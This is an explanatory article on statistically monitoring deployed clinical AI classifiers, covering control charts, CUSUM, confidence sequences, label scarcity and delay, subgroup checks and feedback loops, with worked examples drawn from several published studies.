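Extra rules can make a three-sigma chart more sensitive. One common rule raises an alarm after seven consecutive values on the same side of the mean. Even when nothing has changed, such a run occurs about every 127 days on average, so adding the rule would make false alarms several times as frequent.

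### The FDA researchers' experiments

Zamzmi and colleagues combined OOD scores with both charts. Their method turns each image into features, measures how far the features lie from the average of the training images, and plots the result. For the distance they tried Mahalanobis and cosine similarity. The latter compares the directions of two feature vectors A and B:

cosine similarity = A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

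It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so an unusual image should have a low value.

The features came from three kinds of network. The first was an autoencoder trained on images without labels. The second was trained to sort images into two classes. The third used contrastive learning, which pulls the features of similar images together and pushes those of dissimilar images apart. For CT scans, the two classes were axial slices (horizontal cross-sections) and slices in other directions, which counted as OOD, so the networks had seen labelled examples of the images they would later need to detect. For chest X-rays, the classes were healthy and abnormal, and the networks saw no OOD images in training.

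The researchers first applied the three-sigma rule to single images. The table gives the results with cosine similarity.

| Features | OOD CT slices flagged | Ordinary CT slices passed | Non-chest images flagged | Ordinary chest X-rays passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.4% | 98.9% | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| Two-class network | 98.0% | 83.0% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Contrastive network | 98.5% | 88.4% | 93.2% | 94.8% |

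The autoencoder missed almost every wrongly oriented CT slice but caught most of the non-chest images, such as MRI scans and bone X-rays. Zamzmi and colleagues explain that the autoencoder's features for all CT slices were at similar distances from the training data.

Subtler differences were harder to detect. For children's chest X-rays among adult ones, the method flagged 85.4% of the children's images and passed 85.1% of the adults'. With American adult X-rays as the reference, it flagged 85.2% of adult X-rays from a Spanish hospital and passed 82.6% of the American ones. If a hospital took 100 ordinary X-rays a day, an 85% pass rate would produce about 15 false flags daily. If scores followed a normal distribution and new images resembled the training images, a three-sigma rule would wrongly flag only about one image in 370. The actual rate is much higher, so at least one of these assumptions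 fails for single images.

To test monitoring over time, the researchers simulated a hospital that receives 100 images a day for 60 days, and averaged the cosine similarity of each day's images. For the first 30 days, 0–1% of images were OOD. From day 31, the share rose to 3–5% in the CT stream and 2–4% in the chest X-ray stream, an increase of only about three OOD images a day.

In the CT stream, CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34, and most later days stayed close to the lower limit without crossing it. In their preprint, Zamzmi and colleagues put that alarm on day 37 and suggested that it might have been an anomaly. In the X-ray stream, CUSUM raised an alarm on day 31, the first day of the change, while the daily averages on the three-sigma chart approached the limit. CUSUM also quickly detected a rise in the share of children's X-rays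 among adult ones to 3–5%, but it had raised false alarms before the rise began.

### Which standard deviation sets the limits

The comparison between the two charts depends on how the limits for daily averages were set, which the paper leaves unclear. The average of 100 independent images varies only a tenth as much as a single image, so if σ is the standard deviation for single images, a three-sigma chart of daily averages should have limits at μ_0 ± 0.3σ. But Zamzmi and colleagues write that they judged both single images and daily batches against a three-sigma range based on the mean and standard deviation of in-distribution images. If this means the standard deviation of single images, as the wording suggests, the limits for daily averages are ten times too far from the mean.

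If four of a day's 100 images were OOD, they would have to lie an average of 75σ from the normal mean to move the daily average by 3σ, whereas 7.5σ would be enough with the correct limits. Cosine similarity scores can be 75σ from the mean if ordinary images are very alike, for example if their scores average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the OOD images score 0.20. The daily averages did come near the limits, so either the OOD images were that far from the mean or the researchers used narrower limits than the text describes.

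The paper attributes the three-sigma chart's weak results to averaging, which obscures the unusual images. But averaging also reduces noise, and limits scaled correctly for that would make the chart more sensitive. The experiments may therefore overstate CUSUM's advantage, although the run lengths calculated above are good reason to prefer it for small, lasting shifts.

The false-alarm results are also thin. An appendix table in the preprint by Zamzmi and colleagues reports how CUSUM performed with different allowances.

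| k | Delay, CT | Delay, chest X-rays | False alarms in either stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 days | 1 day | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 days | 2 days | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 days | 2 days | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 days | 2 days | 0 |

A smaller k shortened the delay with no apparent increase in false alarms, but the simulation had only 30 days without drift. Even a chart that averages one false alarm every 169 days has more than an 80% chance of producing none in 30 days. Measuring how a small k affects the false alarm rate would take many simulated streams or much longer ones.

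Zamzmi and colleagues simulated every stream with an abrupt change in the share of OOD images, and they acknowledge that real drift may be more complex. They monitored similarity to the training images, not the accuracy of a diagnostic model. The results therefore show how quickly a chart can detect a few wrong images a day, which is useful for catching a misrouted feed, but not whether it would detect a loss of accuracy.

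The paper also says that control charts adjust their thresholds as data change, but in the experiments the thresholds came from the training images, a fixed reference. Thresholds that followed recent data could shift along with a slow decline and fail to flag it.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the hospital runs one on each of 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

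1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

A three-sigma control chart has a much smaller daily chance of a false alarm, 0.27%, but the chance of at least one is still 8% over 30 days and 63% over a year. Control charts are designed to make false alarms rare, though some will eventually occur.

A hospital may add each day's cases to all the earlier ones and test again. The results are then no longer independent, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated this with simulated series of ones and zeros whose true mean was 0.6. They calculated a lower confidence bound, a value that should lie above the true mean no more than 10% of the time. The textbook bound was wrong about as often as intended when it was used once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. But when they recalculated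 it repeatedly as each of 1,000 series grew to 1,000 observations, the share of series in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. The shares must shrink over time because monitoring has no planned end. If the total is 10% and each look gets half the share of the one before, the tenth look gets only 0.01%. If the shares are instead inversely proportional to the square of the look's number, the tenth gets 0.06%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that both corrections gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous monitoring, because the corrections treat successive looks as if they shared no data.

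### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with a stated probability. For an ordinary 95% interval, the guarantee applies to only one sample size. With a confidence sequence, the hospital can check the results after every case and stop at any time while the guarantee still holds.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed value. Suppose the proposal is that the classifier's error rate is at most 10%. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.9 after each error and by 0.9 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the game is fair, because

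0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1

Ville's inequality states that the stake in a fair or losing game has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts. If the stake does reach 20, the hospital can reject the proposal with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly. After 100 X-rays, the stake would have shrunk to about 0.05 if there were 10 errors and grown to about 82 if there were 20. The hospital repeats the game for every possible error rate, and the rates not yet rejected form the confidence sequence. In the simulation with a true mean of 0.6, a bound built by betting stayed within its 10% error limit under continuous monitoring.

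### Testing for a harmful rise in errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. Let R_S be the model's error rate on the baseline population, R_T its rate in use, and ε_tol the increase that the hospital will tolerate. The test calculates an upper bound U_S on the baseline rate and, after t new labelled cases, a lower bound L_T(t) on the current rate. It raises an alarm when

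L_T(t) > U_S + ε_tol

If the true increase never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. A hospital that allows 2.5% for each would have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the life of the model. The test requires no assumption about covariate shift or label shift, but it does require true labels, which may be few and arrive late.

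In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, with an alarm set to sound if error rose by more than 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits sideways triggered the alarm consistently, though Podkopaev and Ramdas consider this arguably the least harmful distortion to a human eye. In another experiment, which added fog to photographs, alarms were consistent only at the highest of three fog levels.

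This guarantee makes the test less sensitive. With 1,000 baseline cases, the upper bound in the simulations was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If the tolerance is 5 points, the lower bound on the current rate must therefore exceed the measured baseline by about 7.5 points before the test raises an alarm. The hospital would consider a true rise of 6 points harmful, but the test would usually never detect it. More baseline cases would bring the upper bound closer to the measured rate.

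A late decline can also take a long time to detect. When the error rate may change over time, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of X-rays wrong for 90 days and 20% after that. With 100 labelled X-rays a day, the average takes another 45 days to reach 10%. One solution, based on work by the statistician Gary Lorden, is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test does. This turns the test into a change detector but gives up the lifetime guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations, or 1,000 X-rays for δ = 0.1%.

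### Other sequential monitors

Conformal test martingales use the same betting idea to test whether cases still come from the same distribution. The method ranks each new case against all the cases so far by how well it fits the model. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets on poor ranks should make no profit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a simple version of this method on simulated data and found three weaknesses. It could not detect a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because there was no earlier period to compare with. It behaved similarly under harmful and harmless slow drift. The accumulated evidence can also start to shrink after a while, as the shifted data become the "new normal", which is the same problem a rolling reference has. They were testing an alternative to their own method and chose which version to test, so other betting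 strategies might do better.

The CUSUM chart proposed by Franck and colleagues monitors calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and how often the events occur. If the classifier gives 100 patients a 30% risk of pneumonia, about 30 should have it. The chart rises when an outcome is more probable under a specified kind of miscalibration than under the model's own probabilities, and falls otherwise. It requires the predictions and outcomes but no access to the model's internals.

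Before monitoring starts, the predictions must be well calibrated, which is often untrue of neural networks. Franck and colleagues corrected a network that distinguished vehicles from animals with the formula

g(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

where x is the original probability. On 10,000 test images, the best fit was δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, which turns a stated probability of 99% into about 66%. A chart that used the original probabilities would have detected a fault that existed from the start.

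### The cost of fewer alarms

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones, and some changes may go unnoticed. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured this trade-off on synthetic patients. Their CUSUM tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It monitored fairness, so it could miss a loss of accuracy that affected all patients without widening the gap.

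The simulation covered 16 diseases with three random cohorts each, for 48 runs. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The first eight windows provided the baseline mean and standard deviation, and the next 12 tested for false alarms. In the last 20, the model increasingly missed ill patients in the disadvantaged group. The alarm threshold was a multiple of the standard deviation, with a fixed minimum.

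| Threshold | Runs with a false alarm | False alarms in total | Average windows to a false alarm | Shifts detected | Mean delay, when detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 11 of 48 | 59 | 10 | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows |
| 6σ | 5 of 48 | 27 | 21 | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows |
| 8σ | 3 of 48 | 11 | 52 | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows |

Raising the threshold from 4σ to 8σ removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms but lost three detections. For a hospital with 100 patients a day, a window would last 12 days, so the mean delay would rise from about 18 days to 34. That increase understates how much detection would worsen, because the average leaves out the shifts that the monitor never detected.

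The averages also hide large differences between cohorts. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three random cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, which had the noisiest baseline and therefore the highest threshold. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not transfer to another, and they recommend no default.

The short baseline probably contributed. A mean estimated from eight windows has a standard error of σ/√8, or about 0.018 with the typical σ of 0.05 in these runs, while the allowance k was only 0.005. If the estimated mean is too low by 0.018, the sum rises by about 0.013 per window with no real change, and would reach the typical 6σ threshold of 0.31 after about 24 windows. A hospital can avoid some of these false alarms by collecting a longer baseline, which delays the start of monitoring, or by choosing a larger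 k, which reduces sensitivity to small shifts.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm means that the data have left their normal range, but someone still has to find out why. Feng and colleagues borrow the distinction between common-cause and special-cause variation from quality improvement in hospitals. Common-cause variation is the predictable variation in any system. For example, a model that predicts blood pressure will always make some errors, and these are acceptable if the model meets the manufacturer's specification, such as predicting within 5 mmHg of the observed value 95% of the time. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as new treatment guidelines that alter how medication relates to later blood pressure.

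Chance variation and special causes need different responses. If the classifier's error rate was high one day by chance, retraining the classifier would waste effort and might make it worse. If there was a special cause, waiting for the error rate to return to normal would expose patients to more mistakes.

To search for a special cause, Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect (fishbone) diagram, in which the drop in performance is the head and groups of possible causes branch off the spine. The groups can follow the kinds of distribution shift. For the X-ray classifier, they could include an epidemic, a new scanner and a revised definition of pneumonia. Any of the three can lower accuracy, so monitoring accuracy alone does not distinguish them. Feng and colleagues describe tests that compare the original model with a refitted one, and so respond only to a change in the relationship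 between inputs and outcomes.

The most obvious explanation for an alarm may be wrong. When CUSUM detected children's X-rays among adult ones, Zamzmi and colleagues warned that age might not be the cause, since the site or imaging method could also have triggered the alarm. The children's X-rays came from a different dataset, so the experiment could not separate these causes.

Information outside the data can sometimes explain a change. Feng and colleagues advise people who monitor models to follow hospital news and subscribe to mailing lists, because hospitals usually announce new policies in advance. They also expect an investigation to involve clinicians, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developers. A radiographer, for example, may know that a scanner received new software on the day the chart began to rise.

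If the cause turns out to be harmless, the hospital needs new reference data, or the chart will keep raising the same alarm. Before replacing the data, it should check the classifier's accuracy on labelled cases from the new period. Otherwise, it may accept worse performance as the new baseline.

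## Measuring performance when true labels are late and few

A control chart or sequential test needs true labels to track a classifier's accuracy. Hospitals usually get few of these labels, often months late. How much effort to put into collecting them depends partly on how often deployed models get worse.

### Do models in use get worse?

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. The table compares each system's results before release with its results from the seventh month of use onward.

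| System | What it predicts | Usual wait for the true label | AUROC, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 82%, 78% | 1.01, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection | 3–14 days | 80%, 75% | 0.99, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 84%, 82% | 1.02, 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 86%, 79% | 1.03, 0.89 |

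AUROC fell by 2 to 7 percentage points. The calibration slope is the number b in

logit(actual risk) = a + b · logit(predicted risk)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1, and a slope below 1 means that its predictions are too extreme. For system A, a had moved to −0.36 and b to 0.71. If both numbers come from the same fit, about 65% of the patients given an 80% risk went to intensive care, and about 8% of those given a 5% risk.

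Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declines earlier than AUROC. In the first three months, the average calibration slope fell by 0.08, while AUROC fell by only 1 point, a drop that could be due to chance. System D fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC fell by 3 points in the first six months.

Calibration declined as more inputs were missing, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not yet come back. The decline had almost no association with changes in patient demographics. These associations, drawn from at most 24 months of data per system, do not establish that missing inputs caused the decline. The study covers only four anonymised systems, and outsiders cannot check the results because the data are restricted.

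An earlier study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found much less decline. It used records of about 371,000 hospital stays from a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre in Germany. For each hospital, the researchers trained three models on data from earlier years to predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury, then tested them on data from 2018–2021 at the community hospital and 2019–2021 at the heart centre. AUROC stayed between 90% and 98%, with no statistically significant difference between any two years.

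Even so, the models at the community hospital raised more alerts over time. The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. That is about 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients, nearly all of them false. The rise began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think longer patient records were the likely cause. Alerts did not increase in the same way at the heart centre.

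The researchers nevertheless conclude that the models remained equally useful, because net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit counts the ill patients a model catches and subtracts a penalty for false alerts:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false ones, N the number of patients and t the alert threshold. The sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so a false alert cost only 1/36 as much as a caught case was worth. By this measure, the 53 extra alerts did as much harm as missing 1.5 cases. Nurses who have to answer the alerts might judge them more harshly.

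The design of the two studies may explain part of the difference. Kopanitsa studied systems in daily use, while Cabanillas Silva and colleagues ran theirs on past records. A past record may contain a laboratory result that had not arrived when a live model would have needed it. The German test also used everything recorded up to discharge, because the diagnosis codes did not show when an illness began. Its high AUROCs therefore do not measure how well the models would have warned of an illness in advance.

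Evidence of decline also comes from outside these hospitals. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Vela and colleagues as showing that model quality can drop over time in various applications. But the number of models counted as declining depends on the definition of decline. Between the first and last test years in the German study, AUROC fell for three of the six models and rose for the other three, but none of the falls was statistically significant.

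### How a hospital collects labels

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs researchers' models inside the electronic record system at Stanford's hospitals. The software saves each prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs. A second program, called a LabelExtractor, runs on a schedule, looks up each outcome once it is known and attaches it to the saved prediction. A dashboard then calculates measures such as accuracy, sensitivity and calibration for all patients and for subgroups.

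One example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge. Nobody can fully score the predictions made on 1 March until 31 March. If the model gets worse on 1 March, the full scores available before then cover only patients who left in February or earlier.

Using only the labels that arrive early gives a hospital a distorted picture. Suppose 100 patients go home on the same day, 15 return within 30 days, and 6 of those return in the first week. After a week, the hospital knows the final labels of only those 6 patients, all "readmitted", because the other 94 could still return. To avoid this bias, the hospital has to wait until 30 days have passed for everyone in the group. The same problem could affect Kopanitsa's system D, which predicts outcomes within 30 days but has labels that can arrive after 7, when only patients who have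 already had the bad outcome can have a final label.

Some outcomes are available much sooner. Corbin and colleagues tested DEPLOYR with 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal, so the true label arrived with the result. The models ran silently for five weeks in early 2023, with their predictions hidden from clinicians. All 12 had a lower AUROC than in tests on past data, with drops ranging from 1 point for calcium to 8 points for sodium.

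The researchers name drift as one possible reason, but also suggest that some inputs in the research database were not available in time for live predictions, and that the two systems recorded some inputs differently. A drop between the original test and the first weeks of use therefore does not show that a model has worsened over time. A silent trial gives a fairer baseline for later monitoring because it uses the same data feed as the live model. It also gives labels that the model's advice has not affected.

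### How many labels it takes

Suppose the X-ray classifier was 90% accurate at release, and the hospital wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 85%. It labels a random sample of recent X-rays and raises an alarm if accuracy in the sample is too low. The number of labels it needs is

n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The value z_α sets the chance of a false alarm and is 1.645 for 5%. The value z_β sets the power, the chance of detecting a fall of this size, and is 0.842 for 80%. With these numbers,

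n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

With about 250 labels, the hospital would raise an alarm if fewer than 87% of the sampled answers were correct. This would happen 5% of the time if accuracy were still 90%, and 80% of the time if it had fallen to 85%.

The next table shows how the number depends on the size of the fall. The last column is for a subgroup that makes up 10% of patients, assuming the hospital labels patients at random.

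| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed | Labels needed in all, for a 10% subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 700 |
| 85% | 250 | 2,500 |
| 87.5% | 950 | 9,500 |

Detecting a fall half as large requires a sample nearly four times as large. If the hospital knows in advance which subgroup to check, it can label only those patients' X-rays and needs just 250 labels. It still has to wait about 25 days for 250 such patients to come in, at 100 X-rays a day in total.

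These figures assume that the hospital knows the old accuracy exactly. If it also has to estimate the old accuracy, it needs about 540 labels from each period. The figures also assume a single planned test. A hospital that checks the result after every new label needs a method designed for repeated checks, such as a confidence sequence, and will usually need more labels.

Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate, because every patient counts towards it, whereas only ill patients count towards sensitivity. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 110 ill patients. If 10% of patients are ill, the hospital has to label about 1,100 patients to find that many. To detect the same fall in a subgroup that makes up 10% of patients, it would have to label about 11,000.

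The time needed to collect the sample adds to the wait for each label. If the hospital can afford five labels a day and each takes 30 days to arrive, it needs about 80 days after accuracy falls to get 250 labels for X-rays read since then. In that time the classifier reads 8,000 X-rays, and a rise of 5 percentage points in its error rate means about 400 additional mistakes.

### Finding a decline that affects one group

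An average can hide poor performance in one group of patients. Kundu and colleagues trained a breast-cancer model on 217,672 mammograms from a US hospital system and compared its results across groups. The model was trained to predict the radiologist's assessment, so a positive label meant a suspicious image or known cancer, not always a confirmed tumour. Sensitivity was 68% overall but 51% for white women aged 80 and over, a shortfall that the figure for white women as a whole did not show.

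The choice of measure also affected which groups the model seemed to perform badly on. Sensitivity fell with age but AUROC improved, which is possible because sensitivity depends on the alert threshold and AUROC does not. Adjusting the threshold for the oldest group raised its sensitivity by about 5 points, but it stayed below the overall average.

Some groups were too small to judge. The data contained only 19 positive mammograms from American Indian and Alaska Native women. If the true sensitivity is 68%, an estimate from 19 cases has a 95% margin of error of about ±21 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point fall would take about 140 positive cases. To find that many from this group at the same rate, the hospital system would need 1.6 million mammograms in all.

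Checking many groups also produces false alarms by chance. Kundu and colleagues divided the women and images into 25 groups by age, race, breast density, camera angle and scanner. With the Bonferroni correction for 25 tests, which limits these false alarms, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 540 labels in each group instead of 250.

To test monitoring over time, the researchers drew 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms from their data and tracked sensitivity with a CUSUM chart. In the second half of the batches, they raised the share of one group on which the model performed poorly, either women aged 80 and over or Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, by 30 percentage points. The chart detected both changes quickly, with a few false alarms.

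However, the chart tracked sensitivity across the whole batch, so it detected a change in the mix of patients but would probably miss a decline confined to one group. Women aged 80 and over accounted for 6.5% of the positive mammograms. If the model's sensitivity for them dropped by 20 points and nothing else changed, overall sensitivity would fall by only 1.3 points. A hospital would need a separate chart for the group to notice the drop.

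The result for Pacific Islander women is even weaker. It rests on 67 positive mammograms that the simulation drew repeatedly, and the group's lower sensitivity was not statistically significant in the original data. The chart may therefore have responded to a difference that arose by chance.

### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

A warning that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem using the example of a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor either books a follow-up appointment or sends the patient home with standard care.

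Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted under standard care. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, is then 40%. If doctors book follow-ups for all 100 and prevent half of the readmissions, only 20 patients are readmitted and the measured PPV falls to 20%, even though the model is as good as before.

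The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome, can be biased in the other direction. Suppose 45 of the 900 unflagged patients would return under standard care, for an NPV of 95%. Doctors book follow-ups for 100 patients who look frail, including 25 of the 45 who would return. Among the 800 who receive standard care, 20 return, so the measured NPV is 97.5%. The doctors' judgement makes the model look better than it is, which could hide a real decline.

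The pneumonia classifier is less affected by this problem, because later treatment cannot change whether a patient had pneumonia on the day of the X-ray. But its prediction may affect who gets a further test, and so whose true label the hospital learns. Corbin and colleagues describe a similar loss of labels for their laboratory models. If doctors stop ordering tests with predictable results, the hospital will stop getting labels for the cases that were easiest for the model to predict.

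Retraining on distorted outcomes can make matters worse. A readmission model trained on the 100 flagged patients above would predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If doctors then stopped booking follow-ups for such patients, 40% would be readmitted.

### Correcting for treatment

Feng and colleagues, who include researchers at the FDA, correct the score by asking what would have happened to each patient under a particular kind of care. Write Y(0) for the outcome under standard care, with 1 meaning readmission. The PPV they want is

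Pr(Y(0) = 1 | the model predicts readmission under standard care)

The hospital sees Y(0) only for patients who received standard care, and these may be healthier than the rest. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to patients who were unlikely to receive standard care. For m flagged patients, the estimate is

PPV = (1/m) Σ 1/p_i

where the sum includes only patients who received standard care and returned, and p_i is the probability that patient i would receive standard care.

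Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients have a 60% risk of returning under standard care and the other 50 have a 20% risk, for an average of 40%. Doctors give standard care to 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Of those who get it, 3 of the 5 higher-risk patients and 5 of the 25 lower-risk patients return. A simple count gives 8 of 30, or 27%. Weighting counts each of the 3 as 10 patients and each of the 5 as 2, which gives 40 of 100, the correct PPV.

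The hospital can assign care at random with probabilities it sets itself, or it can leave the choice to doctors and estimate the probabilities from their past choices. Feng and colleagues pair each option with three things to monitor, which gives six procedures, all based on CUSUM.

| What the chart tracks | Assumptions if care is random | Assumptions if doctors choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Every patient has some chance of each kind of care | The same, and no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of care and the outcome |
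| PPV and NPV in chosen subgroups | As above | As above |
| Overconfident risk predictions | Neither of these | No unrecorded factor affects both the choice of care and the outcome |

If doctors choose the care, the first two kinds of chart also need a preliminary phase in which the hospital learns how doctors respond to the model. Every patient must have some chance of receiving each kind of care, and this becomes harder to ensure as the model improves. If doctors trust the model enough to book a follow-up for every high-risk patient, none of them receives standard care, and no weighting can recover the missing outcomes.

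The third chart compares each outcome with the risk the model predicted for the care the patient received, so it doesn't need the weights. If the model predicts an 80% risk for a group and 60% return, it overestimates the risk by 20 points. The chart adds up such gaps, after subtracting a tolerance, for all patients and for chosen subgroups. The chart requires a model that predicts a risk under each kind of care and was well calibrated from the start. An alarm is also harder to explain than a fall in PPV, because it may come from a small group or from a fault present at release.

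In 12 simulated settings, Feng and colleagues made patients' risk rise suddenly after 500 cases. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, the chart for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. A chart that ignored treatment was the fastest when the change affected everybody, but partly because the measured PPV had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other settings it was among the slowest.

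Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients under standard care, because random assignment left fewer patients under standard care. Feng and colleagues conclude that, for their example, tracking overconfidence while doctors choose the care is a reasonable option. They leave simulating what happens when the assumptions fail to later work. The assumptions could easily fail in a hospital, for example if a doctor books a follow-up because a patient seems confused and nobody records the confusion.

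Random assignment removes that worry, but someone who needs a follow-up may not get one. Corbin and colleagues consider randomised studies appropriate when it is uncertain which option is better. DEPLOYR can also randomise whether the doctor receives the model's output.

### Adding machine-made labels to a few true ones

A hospital with few true labels may be able to get imperfect ones cheaply, for example from a program that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measure the classifier's error against machine-made labels on many cases, then use a few true labels to correct the estimate.

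Suppose that in one period the hospital has N cases with only machine-made labels and n cases with both kinds. Let ℓ be the loss, which is 1 if the classifier's answer differs from the label and 0 if it agrees. The estimated error rate is

R̂ = η · A + B − η · C

where

- A is the average loss against machine-made labels on the N cases
- B is the average loss against true labels on the n cases
- C is the average loss against machine-made labels on the same n cases

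The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine-made labels. With η = 0, it uses only the true labels.

For example, let η = 1. The classifier disagrees with the labelling program on 8% of 1,000 X-rays. On another 100 X-rays, which a doctor has also labelled, the classifier's error rate is 12% by the doctor's labels and 9% by the program's. The program's labels therefore understate the error rate by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 12% − 9% = 11%.

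The correction is useful because it is often easier to estimate than the error rate. If the doctor and the program disagree on only 5 of the 100 X-rays about whether the classifier was wrong, the estimate of 11% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 points from the doctor's labels alone. The hospital would need almost 190 labels from doctors to reach 2.4 points without the program.

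A poor labelling program makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. If the program starts to miss more cases of pneumonia, its errors also appear among the cases that doctors have labelled, and the correction changes accordingly. The method sets η from recent data so that it relies less on the program when the program's labels are uninformative. For the estimate to stay unbiased, η must depend only on earlier periods.

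The alarm follows the same rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts, but uses the corrected estimate instead of the measured error rate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm has the same limit, however bad the machine-made labels are.

This guarantee requires the cases with true labels to come from the same population as the others in each period. A random sample meets this condition, but a hospital that learns the true label only for patients who had a further test would get the wrong correction. The labels must also be correct, so the method does not remove the distortion that treatment causes.

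In the experiments, each period had 1 case with a true label and 15 without. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs, and a larger network produced the machine-made labels. The classifier's average error passed the limit after 600 periods. The new method raised an alarm at about period 760, compared with 800 for true labels alone. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. In the second experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder after period 200, and its average error passed the limit at period 280. The alarm came at about period 500 with machine-made labels and 530 without them.

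The gain was modest, with the delay after the limit 20% shorter in the first experiment and 12% shorter in the second. For a hospital with 100 X-rays a day and the same proportion of labels, a delay of 160 periods instead of 200 would mean 26 days instead of 32, plus the wait for the labels. These delays also depend on allowing a generous 25% chance of a false alarm over the life of the model. A hospital that wanted 5% would have to wait longer.

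Better labelling models helped more. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at about period 509 with the weakest of five models and at 450 with the strongest. A hospital could even use the classifier it is monitoring as the labelling model, but this needs a different loss, because the classifier's error rate measured against its own answers would always be zero. Zhang and colleagues instead used the squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and its answer, which is larger when the classifier is less confident. With this loss, the alarm on the photographs came at about period 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

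### The case for making such tests standard

Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard for clinical AI. They say current checks are manual and sporadic, so patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline. They call a method statistically valid if it has known error rates under assumptions fixed in advance and others can reproduce its results. To monitor performance, the hospital would set the tolerated loss at the largest clinically acceptable value.

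Knowing a test's error rates would make it harder to mistake a lack of data for evidence that the model still performs well. If a hospital labels 50 X-rays and finds no significant decline, the result is only weak evidence that performance has held up, because a test with so few labels would usually miss a fall from 90% to 85%. But even a valid test can mislead if the labels are distorted. In the readmission example, it would correctly detect that the measured PPV had fallen from 40% to 20%, even though the model had not got worse.

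In a September 2025 request for public comment, the FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, where they get the data, what triggers a response, and how people's use of a device affects its results.

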